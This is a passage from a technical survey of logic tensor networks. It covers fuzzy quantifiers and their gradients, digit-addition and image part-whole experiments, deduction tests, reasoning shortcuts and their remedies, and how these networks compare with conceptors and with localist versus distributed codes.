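$$\text{all:}\;\; 1 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-a_i)^p\Big)^{1/p} \qquad\quad \text{some:}\;\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

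With p = 1, "all" and "some" are both the average. As p grows, "all" approaches the smallest value and "some" the largest. An earlier version used the minimum for "all". Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2017), in *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation*, replaced it with an average because with the minimum, a single tailless cat would make "every cat has a tail" false.

### One rule on three individuals

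The table applies the rule "every A is B" to three individuals. The last two columns give slopes, which measure how fast the truth of the whole rule changes as that individual's value for A or B increases.

| Individual | A | B | A → B | Slope for A | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.58 | −0.37 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

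The implication falls short of 1 by e = a(1 − b), which is 0.18, 0.42 and 0.05 for the three individuals. With p = 2, the mean of the squares is 0.0704 and its square root, E, is 0.265, so the rule is true to degree 0.735. The degree of truth would be 0.650 with p = 6 and 0.58 with the strict minimum. It therefore means little unless p is also given, and the same holds for a conceptor's quota and its aperture.

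The slopes come from differentiating the formula for "all":

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i} = -\frac{e_i(1-b_i)}{nE}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b_i} = \frac{e_i\,a_i}{nE}$$

Individual 2 violates the rule most, so it has the steepest slopes. If we could adjust the values directly, a step of 0.1 times each slope would lower its A from 0.6 to 0.563 and raise its B from 0.3 to 0.332. With the smaller changes to the other individuals, this would raise the rule's truth to 0.762. In a real network, the step changes the weights inside A and B, so the values also shift for any other individual with a similar vector.

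A has the largest slope in the table, and it is negative. Training can therefore satisfy "every A is B" by making fewer things A, and the rule is fully true if nothing is A. Other formulas have to prevent this. Real Logic also writes labelled examples as formulas, such as "for all positive examples x, A(x)". Training looks for the parameters that maximise a combined score for all formulas, usually computed with the same kind of average as "all".

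Individual 3 also raises the rule's score, although it belongs to A only weakly. Badreddine and colleagues offer a guarded quantifier, which averages only over individuals that meet a condition. The claim "x is B" is true to degree 0.485 when restricted to individuals with A above 0.5. The guard passes no gradient to A, so training cannot improve this score by changing A slightly.

### Operators that stop learning

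Some fuzzy formulas provide little or no gradient for training. In Łukasiewicz's logic, "a and b" is max(0, a + b − 1). If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the result is 0 and stays at 0 when either value changes slightly, so the gradient is zero even though the formula is completely false. If "and" is the minimum, only the smaller value receives a gradient. Using the product for "all" fails on long lists, because a hundred values of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003 and the gradients are almost as small.

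Badreddine and colleagues chose the product connectives and the averages above partly because van Krieken and colleagues had found that they train well. But the slope of ab with respect to a is b, so if both are 0, neither can improve. Badreddine and colleagues therefore replace each value a in a conjunction with (1 − ε)a + ε for a small ε, which makes the slope small but not zero. They also report exploding gradients in the average for "all" when every error approaches zero. For p = 2 the complete derivative can never exceed 1/√n, so the trouble is more likely numerical, because at exactly zero error a computer multiplies an infinite factor by zero. Keeping each error at ε or above avoids this too.

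Łukasiewicz's logic keeps "A or not A" fully true for every value of A, but the product formulas do not. When A is 0.5, they give both "A or not A" and "A implies A" a truth value of only 0.75. Training on the rule "every A is A" would therefore push values away from 0.5, although the rule contains no information. Similarly, in fuzzy conceptor logic, C is below itself only to degree 0.667.

*logLTN* (2023) instead moves the calculation into logarithms, where the product ab becomes log a + log b. The slope with respect to a is then 1/a, whatever the value of b.

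For the quantifier "some", a high p gives the largest gradient to whichever option is already truest, which is a matter of chance at the start of training. On one task, Badreddine and colleagues got poor results when they used p = 2 from the beginning, and their best results when they raised p gradually from 1 to 6.

### Learning a concept without labels for it

That task was to add handwritten digits. The network saw pairs of images and their sum, but never the label of a single digit. For images x and y with sum n, the rule was

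$$\exists\, d_1, d_2 : d_1 + d_2 = n \;\; \big(\mathrm{digit}(x, d_1) \wedge \mathrm{digit}(y, d_2)\big)$$

If the sum is 3, only the digit pairs (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) qualify, so only these receive gradients. The figures in the table are percentages of correct sums. The ordinary network in the table had to sort image pairs directly into 19 possible sums, or 199 for two-digit numbers. DeepProbLog is another system with built-in symbols.

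| Task and number of training examples | Ordinary network | Logic tensor network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit, 30,000 | 95.95 | 98.04 | 97.20 |
| One digit, 3,000 | 70.59 | 93.49 | 92.18 |
| Two digits, 15,000 | 47.19 | 95.37 | 95.16 |
| Two digits, 1,500 | 2.07 | 88.21 | 87.21 |

The advantage is greatest when data are scarce. It probably comes from the built-in knowledge of addition rather than from fuzzy logic, because DeepProbLog uses a different logic and does about as well. About one run in five got stuck at the start, and the team averaged the best 10 of 15 runs for both the logic tensor network and the ordinary network. The DeepProbLog figures come from an earlier paper, so the small differences between the two logical systems mean little.

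### Parts and wholes in images

Donadello and colleagues tested rules on photographs from PASCAL-Part, a dataset of 10,103 images in which people had drawn boxes around 20 kinds of object and 39 kinds of part. The task was to name the contents of each box and decide which boxes show parts of the objects in other boxes. An existing detector, Fast R-CNN, supplied the vector for each box, which consisted of a score for every category and the coordinates of two corners. The rules included "nothing is part of its own part" and lists of each object's possible parts.

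They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. For indoor objects, the network with rules scored 0.800 at naming boxes, and Fast R-CNN scored 0.756. At finding parts, the network scored 0.598, against 0.172 for a simple method based on how far one box lies inside another. It also did better on both tasks than the same network trained without rules, a comparison that isolates the effect of the rules. But Fast R-CNN scored higher at naming boxes for animals and vehicles, by 0.05 and 0.037 respectively.

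The researchers then randomly corrupted between 10% and 40% of the training labels. Both versions got worse, but the gap between them widened as the errors increased. This is to be expected, since a label that wrongly marks a wheel as part of a cat conflicts with a rule, and the rule counteracts the label's effect on the predicate. With half of the indoor training data removed, the network with rules scored 0.767 and 0.623. The second figure is higher than with all the data, so differences of two or three hundredths may well be noise.

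### Asking questions after training

Because the predicates have names, a user can write a new formula and compute its truth from the trained network. Badreddine and colleagues trained a network to label crabs by colour and sex, with rules that no crab is both blue and orange or both male and female. They then computed the truth of three formulas that were not in the training set. "Every blue crab is not orange" moved towards true during training, while "every blue crab is orange" and "every blue crab is male" moved towards false. A user can also query relations between individuals or read out the vector for a name.

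Serafini and d'Avila Garcez's first experiment shows what the rules contribute to such answers. It used 14 people in two groups, with facts about who smokes, who is friends with whom and, for the first group only, who has cancer. Trained on the facts alone, the network reproduced them and added guesses based on similar vectors. It inferred that c and g are both friends of b, because c and g had similar vectors, and that b is not a friend of a. According to the facts, b is a friend of c but not of g, and a is a friend of b. If friendship is symmetric, only the guess about c fits these facts.

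The pair then added general rules, including that friendship is symmetric and that smoking causes cancer. The network now predicted cancer for i and n, two smokers in the second group. It also inferred that m is a friend of i from the fact that i is a friend of m. All the rules reached a truth value above 0.9 except "smoking causes cancer", which reached 0.77 because the facts include two smokers without cancer. This set of formulas is inconsistent in classical logic, but fuzzy logic allows a formula to be partly true. The low value shows the user which rule conflicts with the facts.

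### Tests of deduction

A named predicate is useful for reasoning only if its values follow from the rules. Bianchi and Hitzler (2019), in *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning*, tested this on two small problems with known answers. One was a taxonomy of 25 classes, where each class except the top one was linked to the class directly above it. The rules were that "subclass of" is transitive, that no class is a subclass of itself, and that two classes cannot be subclasses of each other. The network had to infer the remaining subclass relations.

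In the best run, the formulas reached a combined truth of 0.99. The network found 55 of the 81 true relations but also claimed 36 false ones, for an F1 of 0.64. For example, it correctly concluded that cats are animals but wrongly concluded that they are also birds. On relations that were not in the training facts, F1 was 0.51. Overall accuracy was 0.89, but always answering "no" would have scored 0.85.

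The transitivity rule can have a truth of 0.99 despite so many mistakes because it covers every ordered triple of classes, 15,625 in all, and most of them have a false premise, which makes the implication automatically true. The best run used the plain average for "all", so 156 triples could violate the rule completely and its truth would still be 0.99.

In the other problem, the network had to find all the ancestors among 17 people from 22 parent-child links. It received rules such as "every parent is an ancestor" and "an ancestor of a parent is an ancestor", but no examples of ancestors. F1 was 0.77 overall and 0.62 for ancestors more than one generation back, where the network found 22 correct pairs and 25 false ones. Adding two more rules, including "an ancestor's ancestor is an ancestor", raised these figures to 0.85 and 0.72. A conventional reasoner would derive the same ancestors without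 the extra rules, but a logic tensor network uses rules as training signals, so stating a consequence helps even when it already follows from the other rules.

Training time was another limit. With 30 constants and 30 predicates, 5,000 rounds of training on an ordinary processor took 14 seconds for one-place predicates, 150 seconds for two-place ones and 6,500 seconds for three-place ones.

Badreddine and colleagues use a small example to show that querying a trained network does not prove that a formula follows from the ones it was trained on. Suppose the only formula is "A or B", with truth value a + b − ab. A does not follow, since B alone could be true. But the slope of the truth value is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b, so if both start at zero, training raises them together until both are 1. A user who then queries A finds it completely true. Repeating the training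 from the same start gives the same wrong answer.

Their alternative is to search for a counterexample. A second optimisation makes A as false as possible, with a penalty whenever the truth of "A or B" falls below 0.95. It finds a = 0 and b = 1, which refutes the inference. If the search fails, the inference may still be invalid, because gradient descent can miss a counterexample.

### Recent extensions and other designs

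Bianchi and Hitzler's results concern the original software, and they noted that a newer version trained more easily and scored slightly higher. Later work has mostly applied the method to new areas. Rinaldi and Serafini (2026) survey that work in *sLTN* and list recommendation systems, medical decision support, and combinations with large language models. They say that studies of images consistently found an improvement over training on data alone, though Serafini co-invented the method and the Fast R-CNN scores for animals and vehicles are an exception. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses the method to predict the course of processes such as loan applications, and prunes the set of rules.

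Rinaldi and Serafini's own extension is the one closest to recurrent networks, because it adds time steps to the language. Their example is a video in which a handwritten digit gradually appears. The rule

$$\forall\, t, t' \mid \mathrm{next}(t,t') : \big(\mathrm{Complete}(x_t) \to \mathrm{Complete}(x_{t'})\big)$$

says that once the digit is complete in one frame, it stays complete in the next. The software can also compute a separate gradient for each rule and reduce conflicts between them before taking a step, so that easy rules do not hide the failure of a hard one. It reports the truth of each rule during training. So far the extension has only illustrative examples, and its designers say that systematic tests are still to come.

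Other systems build in symbols differently. In DeepProbLog, neural networks supply probabilities for basic facts, and a logic program computes the probability of a conclusion. This treats uncertainty more carefully, since if A has probability 0.5, "A and A" also has probability 0.5, whereas the product formula gives 0.25. But Badreddine and colleagues point out that exact probabilistic inference takes much more computation than evaluating a fuzzy formula. According to *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026), the structure of IBM Research's logical neural networks corresponds one-to-one with the logical formulas. *Tensor Logic* (2025) proposes a programming language in which logical rules and neural networks are both equations between tensors. For instance, the linear part of a recurrent update is X[i,t+1] = W[i,j] X[j,t].

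### Inside a predicate

The predicates in a logic tensor network have names, but the individual parameters inside them have no meaning of their own. In the experiment with 14 people, each person had a vector of up to 30 numbers and each predicate used k = 10 matrices. With 30 numbers per person, "friend" has 36,620 parameters. A user can ask whether m is a friend of i and get a degree of truth, but can't tell which features of m and i produced it. The people's vectors are also distributed representations. When Badreddine and colleagues repeated the experiment with five numbers per person, they had to use principal component analysis to look at the vectors. Smokers and non-smokers seemed to lie on opposite sides of a line, as a linear probe would require.

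The same applies if a predicate takes a sequence as input. Rinaldi and Serafini's language includes a predicate that is evaluated on a whole video at once, and a recurrent network could compute it. The output would then have a name and appear in the rules, but the hidden state would be as hard to interpret as any other. The formulas may also constrain the predicate too little to fix its meaning. A network can satisfy every rule with a predicate that does not mean what its name says, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

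## What is gained and lost between distributed and localist approaches

Researchers disagree about whether a logic tensor network uses a localist or a distributed code. Mossakowski and colleagues call it localist because each predicate has its own network. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb class it as distributed, together with tensor product representations, because each rule becomes a soft constraint on vectors. They also argue that combining learning with reasoning requires a bridge between the two kinds of code, which logic tensor networks help to provide. A user can query the trained network in logic, then decide whether to keep working with vectors or switch to symbols.

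The network uses localist and distributed representations in different parts. To evaluate "m is a friend of i", it takes in two vectors and produces one number. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe this layout in general terms, with one neuron holding the truth value of the predicate and patterns of activity over the input neurons representing the objects. By the 1986 definition, the code is localist for "friend" and distributed for m and i.

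When each predicate has its own network, deleting the network for "smokes" removes that concept and leaves the other predicates intact. But if training also adjusts people's vectors, new evidence that a person m smokes changes m's vector, which can alter the value of every other predicate for m. A designer can instead give several predicates one network with a separate output for each, as is usual in image classification. The predicates then share nearly all their weights, and only the output units are localist.

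Neither kind of code is more powerful in principle. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2005 result by Leitgeb that dynamical systems with distributed representations can represent and solve essentially the same problems as symbolic systems that can withdraw earlier conclusions. But the result provides no method for finding the symbolic counterpart of a given network, so the choice of code still matters in practice.

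### Speaker identification with dialects

Suppose nine speakers belong to three dialect groups of three, and each has made 30 training recordings. An analyst using conceptors feeds the recordings into a 100-unit reservoir, computes one conceptor per speaker, and joins three of them with OR to represent a dialect. With a logic tensor network, the designer creates a predicate for each speaker and each dialect, trains them on the labelled recordings, and adds rules such as

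$$\forall x:\ \mathrm{speaker}_1(x) \to \mathrm{north}(x), \qquad \forall x,y:\ \mathrm{north}(x) \wedge \mathrm{north}(y) \to \mathrm{sameDialect}(x,y)$$

| | Conceptors | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker | A matrix computed from 30 recordings | A trained function |
| One dialect | The OR of three matrices | A trained function, linked to the speakers by rules |
| Adding a tenth speaker | One new matrix and one new OR | A new function, new rules and more training |
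| "x and y share a dialect" | No direct equivalent | A predicate with two arguments |
| Main cost | 10,000 numbers per concept | 72,900 cases for a rule with two variables |

Conceptors make it easy to add a tenth speaker to the earlier nine-speaker experiment, but only while the reservoir stays fixed. Retraining the recurrent network moves every state cloud, so the analyst has to compute all the conceptors again.

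Freezing the nine old speaker functions in the logic tensor network and training only the tenth would leave any errors in the old functions uncorrected. If the function for speaker 3 wrongly accepts the new speaker's recordings, a rule that no recording has two speakers can change only the new function, so it pushes that function to reject its own speaker.

Logic tensor networks are better than conceptors at expressing relations. A conceptor scores one state at a time, and the Löwner ordering expresses only statements of the form "every A is a B". Jaeger's extrinsic logic has quantifiers, but they range over conceptors, not over recordings. An analyst could join two states end to end and compute a conceptor for pairs from the same dialect, though the resulting matrix would have 40,000 entries. Even then, the analyst would have no standard way to write "every speaker shares a dialect with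 someone else".

Conceptors and rules scale with different quantities. A conceptor has N² entries for a network of N units, regardless of the number of recordings, while a rule with k variables has n^k cases for n recordings, regardless of the size of the network. With 270 recordings, a rule with three variables has 19.7 million cases. Training on random batches of 30 recordings reduces this to 27,000 per step, but each step checks only a small sample of the cases.

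The approaches also treat unknown speakers differently. A dialect's combined conceptor readily accepts a voice that lies between two known ones, just as the state (1, 1) in the earlier two-unit example belonged more fully to C OR B than to C or B alone. In the logic tensor network, the first rule above requires only that speaker 1 is northern, so it would be satisfied if "north" were true of everyone. The designer therefore also needs labelled recordings from the other dialects.

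An experimenter could test whether the dialect structure comes from the recordings by assigning the speakers to three groups at random and repeating the procedure. A flexible logic tensor network could still learn the false groups on its training data and make the rules nearly true, and OR would still place each false group above its members. The false groups should fail on speakers outside the training set, so both approaches need to be tested on such speakers. The similarities between the nine speakers' conceptors do not depend on the grouping, so they provide a separate check on whether speakers of one dialect resemble each other.

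Conceptors tolerate noise in the states but don't protect against mislabelled recordings, which become part of the wrong cloud of states. Rules can counteract some labelling errors, as in the experiment with corrupted image labels, but they help less when the recording itself is noisy.

### Correct answers from the wrong concepts

The comparison so far assumes that every recording has a speaker label. Suppose instead that the designer has only dialect labels and a rule that a recording is northern exactly when speaker 1, 2 or 3 made it, with similar rules for the other dialects. The network can then classify every dialect correctly while using the predicate "speaker 2" for speaker 1. It could assign any of three predicates to each of the nine speakers, so 3⁹ = 19,683 assignments fit the rules and labels, and only one is intended.

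A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system predicts the labels correctly and satisfies its rules, but its concepts have the wrong meanings. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues review this problem in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), and several of them had analysed it formally in 2023. Their analysis covers logic tensor networks as well as systems such as DeepProbLog.

In one of their examples, a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops every time it should, even if the training data include every combination. But if an engineer reuses its concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. The network's explanations are wrong even without reuse, because it gives "red light" as the reason for stopping when there is only a pedestrian.

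The number of such shortcuts can be counted. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, α a way of replacing them with other concepts, and β(g) the label that follows from the rules. If the network can learn any replacement, the number of shortcuts is

$$\#\big\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\} - 1$$

The 1 stands for the intended meanings. The count depends on the rules, the training data and the replacements the network can learn. A different training objective can also lower the count by ruling out some replacements that give the right labels.

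Marconato and colleagues give a small example with images of handwritten digits. A network sees a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. There are ten ways to make 9 and six ways to make 5 from two digits, so 60 readings fit. Additional labels reduce the number:

| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit | Shortcuts |
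|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 59 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 14 |
| Sum and product | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

Even with both the sum and the product, the network can still swap 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, because neither operation depends on order. Marconato and colleagues overlook this when they state that the two together leave only the intended reading. The comparison label removes these swaps, and more sums would too. If the training data also include 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the network must read the 5 as 5, and the other three digits follow.

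Addition has no shortcuts when the training data include all pairs of digits and the same classifier is used for both images. This explains why the logic tensor network could learn digits from sums alone. Other rules are less informative. If the label is the exclusive or of two bits, which is true when they differ, swapping 0 and 1 throughout leaves every label unchanged. The same is true if the label is the parity of a string of even length.

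### Predicting where shortcuts occur

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat the rules as a system of constraints and study when it has only one solution. They trace shortcuts to symmetries, which are ways of relabelling values that turn one solution into another. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that this definition assumes every concept takes its values from one shared set, so it does not apply directly to benchmarks that mix colours, shapes and sizes. When Xu padded the sets to equal size on one such benchmark, symmetries failed to explain 90.91% of the pairs of solutions, but they explained all of the pairs when each concept could have its own relabelling.

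Xu then trained networks on digit arithmetic, with ten random starts per task. The networks made 94 errors in which the label was right but the digits were wrong, all when the answer was a product of zero. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so training does not correct a misreading of the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as 0 had, all the errors occurred with 7 instead.

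This is good evidence that the rules determine where errors can persist, but the errors were milder than a systematic swap of two concepts. From each network's ordinary rate of misreading digits, Xu calculated that about 6.2 such errors per network would occur by chance, compared with 9.4 observed. Occasional misreading could therefore account for about two-thirds of the errors.

### Remedies and their limits

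The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. But labelling takes a lot of work, and in the worst case a flexible network needs examples of every combination of concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces this work by using prototypes. The designer labels a handful of examples of each concept, and the network averages their internal vectors to get a prototype. It then assigns each new input to the concept with the nearest prototype. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image per digit is enough to choose between interpretations that fit the labels equally well. Similarly, one labelled recording for each of the nine speakers might be enough, but only if recordings of the same person form a cluster.

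Another remedy is to make the network reconstruct its input from its concepts. This prevents it from merging two digits into one concept, because the merged concept would not specify which digit to draw, but it does not prevent a consistent swap. A designer can also add rules. In the driving example, a rule that red and green lights never appear together helps to separate red lights from pedestrians, provided the data contain pedestrians at green lights. In the addition example, a designer cannot change the rules without changing the task.

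d'Avila Garcez and Odense calculate how much an additional true rule should help. If training has a 30% chance of reaching the intended solution, and the rule excludes others that it would have reached 40% of the time, the chance rises to 0.3/0.6, or 50%. This assumes that training reaches the remaining solutions in the same proportions as before. They warn that a new rule can also change the course of training and make the intended solution less likely.

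The evidence for these remedies is mixed. In the results that Marconato and colleagues collect, concept labels and prototypes prevented all shortcuts in arithmetic and in two benchmarks with images of simple objects. Neither did so in the driving benchmark, and the two other remedies tested there also failed. A designer without concept labels can at least train several networks and compare their concepts. If the networks predict the same labels but have learned different concepts, at least one of them has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts are weaker evidence that there is no shortcut, because the networks may all have learned the same one.

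A conceptor is named after the recordings used to compute it, so its name can be misleading too. If all the recordings of speaker 1 came from one microphone, the conceptor may partly describe the microphone. Rules might expose the error if they connected speakers with something else the analyst could check.

### A survey of 191 studies

A predicate with the right meaning can still be hard to explain. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) graded 191 studies published since 2013 on whether a person can read the representation that connects the neural network to the logic, and whether a person can follow how the system reaches its decision. They placed 74 studies in the lowest of five categories, 110 in the next, and only seven, or 4%, in the top three. They conclude that the gain in explainability is "less evident than imagined".

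One system in the lowest category extracts concepts such as colour and shape from images, then applies explicit rules to them. Zhang and Sheng graded it low because the step from image to concept is hidden in a network's weights. This standard is strict, since a user could still check the rules and the concept values. The grades are also based on each system's design, not on how well people can predict its behaviour. The survey is therefore good evidence that adding logic seldom makes a whole system readable, but weaker evidence about how useful the readable parts are.

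### The localist debate in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists were arguing about what single units mean long before these systems existed. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology: A localist manifesto*, Page (2000) defined a localist model as one that contains localist representations, even if it also contains distributed ones. For example, a localist model can represent a word's features as a pattern across units and still have one unit for the word. By this criterion, logic tensor networks are localist, as Mossakowski and colleagues hold. Page also proposed a general localist model that shared many properties of distributed models and could handle some problems that were difficult for them.

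Bowers (2009) extended the argument to the brain. Some neurons respond very selectively to familiar objects or people, and Bowers argued that localist models explain recordings of these neurons better than the distributed codes that connectionist networks often learn. Plaut and McClelland (2010) replied that Bowers had considered too narrow a range of distributed codes, since sparse distributed codes also have selective units. They saw a deeper problem in specifying which entities a localist unit represents. For example, a neuron that responds to every photograph of an actor might represent the actor, the face or a television series.

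The selectivity that Bowers emphasised occurs in some artificial networks, such as the one that plays Sokoban, although that network did not have exactly one channel per concept. Plaut and McClelland's question about what a unit represents is harder to answer, and because of reasoning shortcuts it applies even to units that a designer has named.

### When a network encodes a set of rules

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, offer a formal answer to part of this question. Their definition needs a map i from each network state to the truth assignments it represents, the set X∞ of states that the network settles into, and a way of combining what those states represent (Agg). In simplified form, the network encodes the rules if

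$$\mathrm{Agg}\,\{\, i(x) : x \in X_\infty \,\} = \text{the truth assignments that satisfy the rules}$$

Their first example has the rules "A is true", "C if A" and "C if B". In logic programming, anything the rules do not support is false, so A and C are true and B is false. The network has one unit for each letter and a hidden unit h. Connections of strength 1 run from A and B to h and from h to C. A has a bias of 1 and the others have a bias of −1. A unit switches on if its input plus its bias is at least zero. Starting from (A, B, h, C) = (0, 1, 0, 1), the network moves to (1, 0, 1, 0) and then to (1, 0, 1, 1), where it stays, with A and C on and B off, as the rules require.

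A network can also settle into a cycle. Suppose two units, A and B, alternate between (1, 1) and (0, 0). If Agg accepts any assignment that appears in the cycle, the network encodes the rule "A and B are both true or both false". If Agg accepts only assignments shared by every state in the cycle, no assignment qualifies, so the result is a contradiction. The choice of Agg is therefore part of the explanation, and the analyst has to justify it.

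The definition is less useful for large hidden states, because it assigns no meaning to hidden units such as h. Two states count as the same if their visible units agree, so most of a recurrent network's activity could go unexplained. The account by d'Avila Garcez and Odense also leaves out chaotic networks, such as those that Jaeger used to recall the Lorenz attractor. A network with a reasoning shortcut can also satisfy the definition. For example, if the driving network swaps pedestrians and red lights, its states still represent assignments that obey the rule for stopping.

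The map also needs restrictions. Consider a unit that switches on only when both its inputs are on. If "on" means true, the unit computes AND. If "on" means false, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same unit computes OR. d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this freedom to choose a map with the philosopher John Searle's claim that, under a suitable mapping, the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar. They suggest judging a map by whether the rules it assigns to a network help that network learn its data, but acknowledge that nobody has yet stated general conditions for this.
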